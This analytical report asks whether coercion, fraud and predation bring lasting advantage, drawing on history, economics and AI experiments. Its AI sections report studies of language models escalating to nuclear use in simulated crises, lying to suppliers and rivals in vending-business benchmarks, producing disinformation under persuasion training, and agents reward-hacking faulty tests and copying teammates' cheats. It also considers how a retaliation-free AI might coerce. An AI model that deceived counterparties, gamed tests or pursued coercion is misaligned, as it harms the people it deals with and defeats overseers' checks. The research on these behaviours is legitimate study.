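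Strong states can also demand more than weak ones. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and half of each group's demands succeed. Counting successes would show no difference between the groups, even though the strong states gained three times as much.

Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states make threats only when the stakes are highest, and found no sign that they do. Their check addresses one kind of selection but not silent concessions. In the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Beardsley raises another worry, about which states decide to build nuclear weapons. States that are ambitious or surrounded by enemies are more likely to want them, and such states might have had unusual success or failure without them.

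### Killing civilians in wars between states

Figures on violence against civilians can understate or overstate how useful it was, depending on which governments chose to use it. Alexander Downes, in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, examined wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found that governments attack civilians mainly for two reasons: to win a long war of attrition while saving lives on their own side, or to remove or subdue the people living in territory they intend to annex. A government desperate to win a war of attrition may lose whatever it does, so the violence looks less useful than it was, but it looks more useful when a state invades a weak neighbor it would probably have defeated anyway.

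Downes and Kathryn McNabb Cochran later tried to correct for this in a study of whether attacking civilians helps win wars. According to *Rethinking Violence*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the 2010 book that contains their study, states were more likely to win if they attacked civilians, but nearly all of these victories were more than 80 years old. Beirut in 1982 was an exception. Victories that old are weak evidence of what attacking civilians would gain today, since conquest itself has become rarer.

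Downes and Cochran also analyzed coercion separately from elimination. A government that bombs a city to force a surrender needs the other side to give in, but one that expels or kills the inhabitants of a province to keep the land needs nobody's agreement. If it can hold the province afterwards, its gain lasts, while a concession made under bombardment may not.

### Terrorism

Terrorist groups resemble Christiano's small faction, which makes demands of a much larger one, more than any army does. *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) examined the 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001 and found that they had achieved three of their 42 policy objectives, or 7 percent. According to the Jerusalem Post, Hezbollah achieved two of the three by driving multinational peacekeepers out of Lebanon in 1984 and Israeli forces out in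 1985 and 2000, and the Tamil Tigers achieved the third by winning partial control over areas of Sri Lanka after 1990.

Groups that attacked civilians more often than soldiers consistently failed, whatever their aims. Abrahms concludes that the choice of target mattered more than the type of aim. One of the three successes ended in 2009, when the Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tamil Tigers.

The main objection to this count is that it depends on how success is defined. Abrahms measured groups against their declared policy aims, which are often very ambitious. By this standard, a group that wants to abolish a state has failed even if it gains power by getting money, recruits or a place in negotiations. He counted the Tigers' partial success but not the more limited successes of other groups. The choice of groups also affects the count, because a list of organizations active around 2001 leaves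 out any that had already won and stopped fighting, such as Algeria's National Liberation Front, which became the country's government in 1962.

Research on smaller gains, such as negotiated settlements, has produced a different answer. *Doing Well by Doing Bad*, published in Political Violence at a Glance, reports that civil wars are more likely to end in a negotiated settlement when rebels kill many civilians. The effect weakens as the killing increases, and it may reverse in the rare cases where rebels kill thousands of civilians a month. A study by Jakana Thomas reached a similar conclusion.

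These findings are compatible with Abrahms's if killing civilians often gets rebels into negotiations but seldom achieves their stated goals. Partial concessions are still a problem for a majority that wants to keep its share, since a group that can extract one may demand another. But a settlement can also require rebels to disarm, which ends their ability to coerce anyone.

### Collective punishment by governments

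Governments that fight rebels often punish the communities around them. Most scholars have expected this to backfire. If an army shells a village regardless of what its people do, the villagers gain nothing by staying away from the rebels, and joining them may at least offer protection or revenge.

In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) examined this question in Chechnya, where Russian forces shelled villages between 2000 and 2005. According to Siroky and Dzutsati, the barrages came on random days, at random intervals and for varying lengths of time, without evidence of enemy movement. Lyall paired shelled villages with similar unshelled ones and compared the change in insurgent attacks. Attacks fell by 24 percent in the shelled villages relative to the others.

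The comparison depends on the shelling having been close to random. Duck of Minerva's *The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency* (2009) questions this on the grounds that an army's supposedly random fire usually follows some pattern. If Russian gunners favored villages where the insurgency was already weakening, insurgent attacks there would have declined even without the shelling. A quieter village also may not mean a weaker rebellion, because men whose relatives died in the shelling may fight later or elsewhere.

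The political scientist Yuri Zhukov found that government violence in Chechnya could increase rebel attacks at moderate levels but reduce them at very high levels. According to Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace, Part II*, his data cover May 2000 to March 2012 and include 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 of rebel violence. In an average locality, fewer than one rebel attack followed a month without government violence, 18 followed a month with 100 government operations, and fewer than one followed a month with 250. Zhukov found the same pattern in data from 71 other countries.

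On these figures, a moderately brutal government does worse than a restrained or an extremely brutal one, which would mean that brutality does not always defeat itself. But the extreme end of the curve is probably based on few observations. The entire Chechen dataset averages about 246 government incidents a month, so very few localities can have seen 250 operations in a single month.

Over longer periods the gains look less secure. *Mass Killings of Civilians in Counter-Insurgency* (Plakoudas, 2015) cites a RAND Corporation study of 30 insurgencies between 1978 and 2008. The study found that mass violence tended to succeed militarily in the short run but cause harm later, such as renewed fighting. In 1876 the Ottoman Empire crushed a Bulgarian uprising within two months, but its massacres outraged the rest of Europe and gave Russia a reason to declare war. The Ottomans lost that war and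 had to cede territory and accept an autonomous Bulgaria.

Violence against civilians has also clearly succeeded in some cases. Saddam Hussein put down the Shia uprising of 1991 with mass killings while other governments only protested, and he ruled for another twelve years. The Bolsheviks used poison gas and destroyed whole villages to end the Tambov rebellion of 1919 to 1921. Thousands of Tamil civilians died in Sri Lanka's defeat of the Tamil Tigers, who have not returned.

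Downes, who studied Britain's campaign against the Boers in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, thinks violence against civilians can work under certain conditions. As Plakoudas summarizes them, the target population and the area of fighting must both be small, the rebels must have no access to outside help, and the local people must be firmly committed to the rebels' cause. A government has little hope of winning over people that committed, and therefore less to lose by hurting them. Sri Lanka met all these conditions, since its army was fighting a minority on an island.

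Violence against civilians can force compliance for a few years, but even a complete military victory may not bring lasting control. Between 1928 and 1932, Italy deported more than half of the nomadic Arab population of Cyrenaica, in eastern Libya, to camps, where 40 percent of those held died within three years. This broke the resistance, but Italy lost Libya in the Second World War. Britain defeated the Mau Mau uprising in Kenya after forcing a million Kikuyu into reserves, but Kenya became independent in 1963. French reprisals led many Algerian villages to declare their support for French rule, which ended in 1962.

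### Simulated nuclear crises between language models

AI models can now play governments in simulated crises, so researchers can observe many nuclear threats without waiting for real ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. Twelve games had a deadline.

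Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action, and then simultaneously chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

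At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning large strikes on the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

These threats rarely worked. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, from alerts and threats to actual strikes, for which he could observe the opponent's response. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of them, and after 18 percent of those that involved the actual use of nuclear weapons. Even then, they only fought less hard. No model in the tournament chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The models won by increasing the violence until the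 other side's position collapsed.

GPT-5.2's record is the most relevant to a morally constrained coalition. In games without a deadline, it usually announced restraint and then showed it. It lost all four of these games against the other models, despite having more nuclear weapons, because they learned that they could escalate safely. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. Its restraint in the games without a deadline included failing to answer attacks effectively. A coalition that never attacks first but reliably resists would not have the same weakness.

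A simulation like this can show how particular models reason when given a crisis to manage, and researchers can repeat it many times at low cost, but it cannot show how often real governments would give way. Nobody dies in the game, the scoring rewards territory, and some prompts included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also mentions an earlier experiment in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

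The numbers are also less solid than they look. All 268 actions come from 21 games, so many of them are moves in the same few disputes. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. All three models are several versions old. The 25 percent rate is close to the 20 and 30 percent that historians of real threats report, but that is probably a coincidence, since success means something different in each case.

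### Coercers who do not fear retaliation

Almost everyone in the historical data had something to lose. Nuclear states feared retaliation and becoming outcasts, and governments that massacred civilians feared foreign intervention or creating more rebels. If such fears explain why threats so often fail, the low success rates are weak evidence of how an actor without those fears would fare.

Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear weapons could give a state leverage if the stakes were extremely high, if its ordinary forces were too weak for its aims, or if using the weapons would have much milder consequences for it than usual. They consider these conditions exceedingly rare. But the conditions might be normal for an AI that does not need breathable air or crops and does not care what other governments think. Downes and Glaser's framework supports the same conclusion, because the factors that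 make a nuclear threat more likely include a large advantage in the damage one can inflict, little vulnerability to attack, and no commitment to norms against using the weapons.

An AI might not be the only actor of this kind. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems seemed to gain credibility because humans had less control over them. A government that fears retaliation could try to make its threats believable by giving control of them to a machine that has no such fear.

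History contains a few partial precedents. In 1945 Japan had no atomic weapons with which to retaliate, and Downes and Glaser count the American threat as a success. Colonial powers usually fought people who could not attack the colonizers' home countries. In *Civilized Barbarism*, MacDonald assembles data on 193 colonial wars between 1816 and 2003 and argues that studies of violence against civilians have given a distorted picture by leaving such wars out. But colonial powers still needed local labor and taxes, and rivals at home and abroad could use a scandal against them.

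Zhukov (2026) uses a game between two armed rivals to model how much such needs matter. A combatant that can recruit abroad or live off natural resources loses little when indiscriminate violence angers people, so it may use such violence even if it expects defiance. Backlash is therefore a poor safeguard against an AI that no longer depends on people's work.

People give in to a threat only if they think doing so will spare them, and Zhukov observes that cooperation offers no protection when an attacker strikes everyone regardless of what they do. If nobody can punish an actor, its victims will readily believe its threats but doubt its promises, because nothing stops it from taking what it demanded and attacking anyway. That doubt gives them a reason to refuse, but it does not protect them from a rival that wants what they have and does not need their cooperation to take it, like the states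 in Downes's data that attacked civilians to clear land they meant to annex.

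## Does fraud give a lasting advantage?

Unlike an invading army, a swindler needs people to cooperate willingly. Customers have to hand over their money and partners have to believe what they hear, and most of them stop once they learn the truth. Whether fraud gives a lasting advantage depends on how much the swindler gains before being exposed and how much the swindler loses afterwards.

Suppose a fraud earns *g* per period and someone exposes it with probability *q* each period. Exposure ends the fraud, and the swindler loses *L* through penalties and damaged trust. On average, the fraud lasts 1/*q* periods and earns *g*/*q*, so it is profitable when *g*/*q* is greater than *L*.

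If a company gains $10 million a year by lying about its products and has a 20 percent chance of exposure each year, the lie lasts five years on average and brings in $50 million. If exposure costs $30 million, the company nets $20 million on average, although 36 percent of such companies lose money because they are exposed within two years. If exposure costs $80 million, the company loses $30 million on average.

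Most of that $80 million might come from lost trust. If, for example, fines make up $9 million and the other $71 million comes from customers who leave and lenders who charge more, a swindler who needs no future customers or lenders risks only the $9 million. The same lie then earns an average profit of $41 million.

A swindler can also become too powerful to punish. Suppose exposure costs $80 million, but nobody can punish the company once it has survived five years. About a third of such companies survive that long. Over the five years the fraud loses about $20 million on average, so it is worth trying only if immunity is worth more than about $62 million to those who reach it, or a little over six more years of the same takings.

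Treating *L* as a fixed sum also makes fast-growing frauds look less attractive than they are, because a court can't take more than a swindler has. Suppose frauds double in size every year until someone exposes them, again with a 20 percent chance each year, and then lose everything. After five years two thirds have collapsed, but the rest are 32 times their original size. Counting those that collapsed, the average fraud has grown tenfold, while an honest competitor growing at 10 percent a year has grown by about 60 percent. If the surviving frauds carry on, nearly all eventually collapse too. Their gains last only if they stop cheating in time or become too powerful to punish.

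### How often corporate fraud pays

Nobody can count undetected frauds directly, so Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated their number from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's former clients came under extra scrutiny, which made it more likely that existing frauds would be discovered. They concluded that only a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any given year. The undetected share could be larger, because even extra scrutiny misses some frauds.

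Companies that regulators do catch lose far more than the fine. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The paper estimates that the damage to companies' reputations, meaning future income lost through lower sales and more expensive contracts and financing, was over 7.5 times the total of all penalties. According to a summary by Larocco (2009), *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books (Digest Summary)*, exposure took away almost four dollars of a company's market value for each dollar that misrepresentation had added.

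These results suggest that companies that commit fraud come close to breaking even on average. A company that inflates its value by $1 and has a one-in-three chance of losing about $4 can expect to lose $1.33, or 33 cents more than it gained. Gains and losses would be equal if regulators caught only one fraud in four. The true rate could be that low, because Dyck and colleagues' estimate of the share of fraud that goes undetected is a minimum.

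This calculation is rough because the companies that regulators pursued may have told bigger lies than most, and the penalties date from before 2003. The losses also fall on shareholders, while the managers who lied may already have sold their shares or collected their bonuses. Fraud can therefore enrich the people who commit it even when it ruins their company, which may partly explain why it is so common. If members of a rival organization cheat for their own benefit, the organization could lose influence while they grow rich.

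### FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX nearly fit the pattern of a fraud that keeps doubling. Sam Bankman-Fried helped found it in 2019, and by January 2022 investors valued it at $32 billion. His trading firm, Alameda Research, was secretly spending FTX customers' deposits on investments, loan repayments and political donations. In November 2022 a leaked balance sheet alarmed the market, and the rival exchange Binance said it would sell its holdings of FTX's token. Customers rushed to withdraw money that FTX did not have, and the company filed for bankruptcy nine days after the leak.

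A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. The next year a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. His political donations had not protected him, and he also lost the influence he had bought elsewhere. FTX had invested $500 million in the AI company Anthropic, and FTX's bankruptcy managers sold that stake for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors. FTX depended on its customers' trust every day, so it had almost no chance of surviving once the fraud was exposed.

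Bankman-Fried had said he was making money to give it away. He was the best-known donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. His Future Fund began making grants in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million by September. Its staff resigned in November and warned that it would probably be unable to honor many of its grants. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's organizations, later agreed to pay the bankruptcy estate about $27 million, the total it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

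So exposure also harmed people who had not cheated anyone. The model's *L* covers only the swindler's own losses, but a coalition that wants its cause to succeed also has to count its allies' losses, including money they must return, projects they started on the strength of a promise, and the trust of people who now suspect the whole movement. A fraud that looks profitable to one member could easily do the coalition more harm than good on average.

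### A thief already shut out of lawful trade

North Korea has much less to lose from exposure, because sanctions already exclude it from most lawful trade. On October 29, 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance. Within days, the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The group usually begins by deceiving an employee. According to Stone (2026), in *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance*, a fake recruiter sends the employee a coding test or an app that installs malware.

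The FBI had also blamed the group for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. That earlier exposure evidently did not stop it. Another theft was not going to lose North Korea any lenders or customers, so *L* in the model was close to zero.

Customers seem to have lost trust in the victim instead. Stone reports that Binance replaced about 95 percent of the missing money from its own funds, but that customers still withdrew a net $4.72 billion in the first days after it reopened withdrawals.

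The gains are large for a poor country. South Korea's central bank has put the North's national income at roughly $30 billion a year, so the $6 billion Binance theft is about a fifth of that, before laundering losses. Radcliffe notes in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that US agencies have repeatedly warned that stolen cryptocurrency is a major source of funding for the country's weapons programs. Weapons can remain after the money is spent, so some of this gain probably meets the definition of a lasting advantage.

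But exclusion has not made North Korea strong. South Korea's national income is nearly sixty times as large, and most of that gap has nothing to do with theft. Isolation harms North Korea every year whether or not it steals, so one more theft does it little further harm. Other countries can still reduce what it earns from theft by securing exchanges and blocking stolen funds, but they have few further penalties to threaten it with.

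### What AI models gain by deceiving

Most experiments on deception by competing AI models impose little or no punishment for lying. They therefore mainly show how readily the AIs lie and how much they gain from it, which corresponds to *g* in the model.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A third model played 20 different people, who chose between two versions of each message, and El and Zou trained the first two models on the winning versions. In a variant, those models also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave.

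Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The largest relative increase was on social media, where the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent and its win rate against the untrained version was 7.5 percentage points above even. Llama also won more often on this task after training, but its disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent.

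The measured lies explain little of the gain in sales. After training on the audience's reasons, Llama's pitches won 5.9 points more often than an even split, while the share that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. Even if every additional lie had turned a loss into a win, lying would account for about a third of a point. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive with either kind of training and in one case gained almost nothing. Human participants chose the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so training made the pitches more persuasive to people, but not necessarily because of the lies. The automated checker may have missed subtler exaggerations. Still, a company that trained a model the same way and removed its false claims might keep most of the benefit.

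Lying brings a more obvious reward in negotiation. *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark from the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, gives a model a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda. The model told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discount it had asked for and failed to get. The supplier matched the invented price, which would save the model about a quarter of the cost of each soda. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately.

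Lies can also damage competitors directly. In a version of the test where several models run machines at the same location, Claude Opus 4.6 steered rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it months later, according to Futurism.

The model with the highest balance, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, never lied and averaged $15,515. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, averaged $14,428. Grok 4.7 made $10,537 and misbehaved in more ways than the two models tested alongside it, lying to suppliers and rivals and hiding duplicate shipments. These results show that a capable model can do very well without lying, but they don't show whether Astra would have earned more by lying.

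Comparing successive Claude models does not settle the matter either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 dropped most of its predecessors' dishonest practices and earned less. But at its highest setting it also reasoned for so long that it had to condense its memory more than twice as often, which could have lowered its score. Opus 5 then reached $11,182 while inventing supplier bids and breaking agreements with rivals, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5.5 refused to join price cartels but still lied to suppliers, and it made about $1,900 less than Opus 5. A better test would run the same model with and without a reliable ban on lying. It would also need to last long enough for suppliers to share what they learn about the model, because a balance taken after one year does not reflect any trust the model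 loses later.

A business about to fail has little left to lose, so the threat of exposure should deter it less. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents, many of which went bankrupt. They found that pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose, and that the agents' options for recovering were often harmful, such as activity on the dark web. A coalition's penalties may therefore be least effective against rivals who are already losing.

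### When cheating spreads inside a coalition

A coalition that has ruled out fraud may still copy it if its AI agents learn from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular test inputs and told agents to report a problem they could not solve as specified.

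Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. The accepted cheat showed agents a method that worked, but permission also seems to have mattered, because 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when they were told only that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests.

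Cheating also spread between neighbors in networks of 256 agents, even though the record did not mark any work as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds after a single planted cheat. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Agents were more likely to cheat again on a new problem when they stayed in the same conversation. In that setting, 70 percent of those who had seen an accepted cheat did so, compared with 32 percent of those who had not.

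Models differed a great deal. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Claude Opus 5.5 also invented prices when bargaining with vending machine suppliers. An AI agent's honesty in one kind of work evidently doesn't reliably predict its honesty in another, so a coalition would need to test its agents on each kind of work it gives them.

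The experiments probably overstate how easily cheating would spread in ordinary work. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test that correct code could not pass, so honest agents always appeared to fail. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments.

### Audits, verification, reputation and refusal to deal

Audits work by raising *q*, the chance of exposure, and the Andersen episode suggests that a fresh look at a company's books does uncover fraud. But Andersen had approved Enron's accounts, and FTX also had outside auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened US rules on corporate reporting in 2002. According to the Rotman School, where Dyck teaches, Dyck and colleagues' estimates imply that the law would be worth its cost even if it cut fraud by only 10 percent of its current level. This calculation doesn't measure how much fraud the law has prevented.

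Among AI agents, catching a cheat may not stop others from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. A note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 percent copied one that the system had accepted. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested that.

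Verification lowers *g* by preventing the liar from profiting. A supplier who asked to see a recent invoice would have no reason to match an invented price. Such checks protect only against the lies they cover. After FTX collapsed, Binance and other exchanges began publishing evidence that they held their customers' coins. This makes it harder for an exchange to spend deposits secretly, but it doesn't keep hackers out.

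Reputation raises *L*, and the companies that Karpoff and colleagues studied show how much it can add. This works when customers and lenders know whom they are dealing with and expect to deal with the same company again. It doesn't work against a fake recruiter who disappears after one conversation, and it wouldn't work against an AI agent that could easily start over under a new name. People could hold such agents' past conduct against them only if the agents had identities that were hard to discard.

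Refusal to deal can raise *L* for a company that needs partners, but against North Korea it has to work by lowering *g*. After the Binance theft, the FBI published the addresses that held the stolen coins and asked exchanges and other firms to block transactions from them. By then the thieves had made thousands of apparently automated transactions to hide where the money came from. Blocking can still reduce what they eventually spend, because they must find someone willing to exchange the coins for ordinary money or goods. But they can use any firm that ignores the list, and as more of the market refuses, the remaining firms can charge more.

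## Does preying on unprotected people build lasting power?

A predator takes its victims' labor, land or savings by force, so unlike a swindler, it doesn't need them to believe anything. It chooses people whom no government or ally will defend. Whether it gains from this depends on the resources it needs to keep them under control.

Suppose a free worker produces 100 a year and earns 90, leaving the employer 10. A captive costs only 30 to feed and house but produces 70 because he works less willingly. Guards cost another 15, and replacing captives who die or escape costs 10. The captor keeps 15, compared with the employer's 10. If captives worked a little less hard and produced 60, the captor would keep only 5 and would earn more by hiring free workers.

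Spain faced all of these problems in Peru. Starting in 1573, it forced more than 200 indigenous communities to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines under the *mita* system. According to *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010), Spain had to pay for administration, enforcement, and journeys of up to 1,000 kilometers each way. It also risked destroying the population it depended on, as earlier Spanish mining had done in the Caribbean. Some men fled, even though they lost their land and community. Even so, the system lasted almost 240 years, and Spain abolished it only after the silver had run out.

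The sugar trade suggests that slavery could outcompete free labor, although Adam Smith considered slavery inefficient. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, report that after Britain freed the slaves in its Caribbean colonies, plantations there could not produce sugar as cheaply as slave plantations elsewhere. Tariffs that protected the colonies' sugar cost British consumers at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. Slavery may explain only part of the difference, because Cuba and Brazil also had more unused fertile land.

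### Slavery wealth and British industry

British ships carried more than 2.5 million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic between 1701 and 1807, over a third of the total for those years. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery had paid for much of Britain's industrialization, and economists have disagreed about it ever since. Simply comparing places that invested in slavery with places that didn't can't settle the question, because those that invested might have prospered anyway.

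Heblich, Redding and Voth (2023), in *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, used the weather to get around this problem. Bad winds lengthened a slave ship's voyage, so more captives died. The traders lost money and were more likely to leave the business. Chance therefore left some traders richer than others, and the researchers traced these traders to their families' home districts. They measured each district's slavery wealth from the compensation claims slaveholders filed after Parliament abolished slavery in 1833. Districts where luck had produced more of this wealth had higher property values, more cotton mills, and a larger share of people working in manufacturing.

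In one economic model, slavery wealth made Britain's national income an estimated 3.5 percent higher in 1833 than it would otherwise have been, a gain worth about ten years of growth at the time. In the places most involved in slavery, the estimated gain was over 40 percent. Owners of capital gained most, but workers also benefited.

Skeptics such as David Eltis and Stanley Engerman reply that the slave trade was too small to have caused the Industrial Revolution. By conventional estimates its profits were about 0.5 percent of national income, although Barbara Solow put the profits from owning slaves at around 5 percent. Some skeptics add that the slave trade paid no better than other businesses, so investors could have earned similar returns elsewhere. The weather evidence shows that extra wealth helped a district to industrialize, but wealth from another source might have done the same.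 The 3.5 percent may therefore overstate what Britain gained by choosing slavery over other investments.

Britain also limited slavery's damage at home by keeping it overseas. Heblich and colleagues point out that slavery did not distort Britain's labor market or political institutions the way it did in the American South. There, according to the economic historian Gavin Wright, slave wealth helped banks and railroads grow but discouraged farmers from adopting labor-saving technology. So a predator can profit more from the same crime if it lives far from its victims.

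### What the victims' regions lost

The long-run damage to the places that supplied the labor is easier to establish. In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, Nunn (2008) estimated how many people each African country lost to the four slave trades between 1400 and 1900. The Atlantic trade took about 12 million people, and the other three took another 6 million. The countries that lost the most people relative to their size are the poorest today. If the slave trades caused this poverty, a country with an average income of $1,249 in 2000 would have had about $1,864 if its losses had been one standard deviation smaller, which is a typical difference between countries.

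Nunn found that slavers took more people from areas that had been densely populated in 1400, which is usually a sign of prosperity. This counts against the alternative explanation that slavers went to places that were already poor. He also compared countries by their distance from the places that bought slaves, such as Caribbean sugar islands, because that distance affected how many people a country lost but had little to do with how well it was developing. This comparison also linked larger losses to lower incomes.

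In Peru, Dell compared districts on either side of part of the *mita* boundary, where altitude, ethnicity and earlier tax records were similar. Households on the side that had supplied forced labor consume about 25 percent less today, and their children are about 6 percentage points more likely to have stunted growth. Spain had discouraged large estates on that side to keep workers for the mines. Landowners on the other side shielded people from the state and lobbied for roads that small farmers still use, though they had no particular wish to help the poor.

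Neither result shows that the predator lost. A Peruvian district can be poor today because Spain took its men for 240 years, even if Spain profited the whole time. Damage to the victims' region reduces the predator's power only if the predator still needs something from the region, such as taxes, soldiers or more workers.

Some of the predators in Africa did live in the region they were damaging. People needed weapons to protect themselves from raiders, and Europeans supplied weapons in exchange for slaves. Many people therefore kidnapped others to arm themselves, which made everyone less safe and increased the demand for weapons. Historians call this the gun-slave cycle. A community that refused to take part could end up poorly armed among raiders, so the pressure to copy them was strong.

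Joining the slave trade rarely led to lasting power. In 1526 the king of Kongo complained to Portugal that traders were enslaving even his nobles and relatives, and the resulting disorder helped bring down his kingdom. In many places small bands of raiders replaced older states, but few of their leaders passed power to a successor. The European buyers did not have this problem at home. The people of Gabon instead resisted the Portuguese violently for centuries, which limited the trade there, but the Portuguese bought slaves further south.

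### Mistreated soldiers and prisoners

A government that preys on its own people may later need them to fight. Lyall, whose study of Chechnya found fewer insurgent attacks after shelling, examined this problem in his 2020 book *Divided Armies*. He scores each army's inequality by how the state treated each ethnic group before the war and the group's share of the army. The score is 0 if the state treated every group as a full member of the nation and 1 if it violently repressed them all. If a quarter of the soldiers come from a violently repressed group and the rest from fully included ones, the score is 0.25.

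Armies with higher inequality scores fight worse. In EGAP's *Q&A with Members*, an interview published by a network of political scientists, Lyall describes armies suffering mass desertion, defection and lopsided casualties as inequality rises. Part of the damage comes from commanders who doubt their soldiers' loyalty and take precautions that weaken the army, including in how they organize its units, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 12-11*, a set of scholarly reviews of the book. Such problems could affect almost any state that represses a minority, since nearly every army that has fought a conventional war since 1800 has included several ethnic groups, five on average.

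States that repress minorities may also have other weaknesses, such as corrupt officers, so inequality might not cause all of the difference. The military harm also depends on how much the state needs soldiers from the repressed group. A rich state with a small repressed minority could leave that group out of the army and lose few recruits, and an army of machines would need no recruits.

Mistreating enemy soldiers can also strengthen resistance, because people who expect to die in captivity have more reason to keep fighting. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argued in *Democracies at War* (2002) that soldiers surrender more readily to democracies, partly because they expect better treatment. In the last weeks of the Second World War in Europe, many German soldiers tried to reach American or British lines to avoid surrendering to the Soviets. A reputation for decent treatment can therefore reduce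 the fighting a coalition has to do, although the Soviet Union captured Berlin without such a reputation.

### Britain gives up the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is probably the best historical test of what happens when a leading power gives up a profitable form of predation while its rivals continue. Shortly before Parliament banned the trade in 1807, British ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar. Sugar from the British Caribbean was worth about 4 percent of Britain's national income. Kaufmann and Pape found that both British shares were still rising before the ban.

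They estimate that the campaign cost Britain an average of 1.8 percent of national income every year from 1808 to 1867. That is about half the gain that Heblich and colleagues attribute to slavery wealth, though the two estimates use different methods. Nearly all of the cost was business that Britain gave up, mostly in the slave trade itself and in exports to its Caribbean colonies. The warships, courts and diplomacy used to stop other countries' slave trading cost only 0.05 percent of national income a year. But about 5,000 British people died in that effort, mainly sailors who caught diseases off West Africa.

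Britain's total sacrifice depends on how much its slave economy would have grown without the ban, which nobody can observe. But people at the time knew they were making a sacrifice. The £20 million that Parliament set aside in 1833 to compensate slave owners was about 5 percent of a year's national income, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025).

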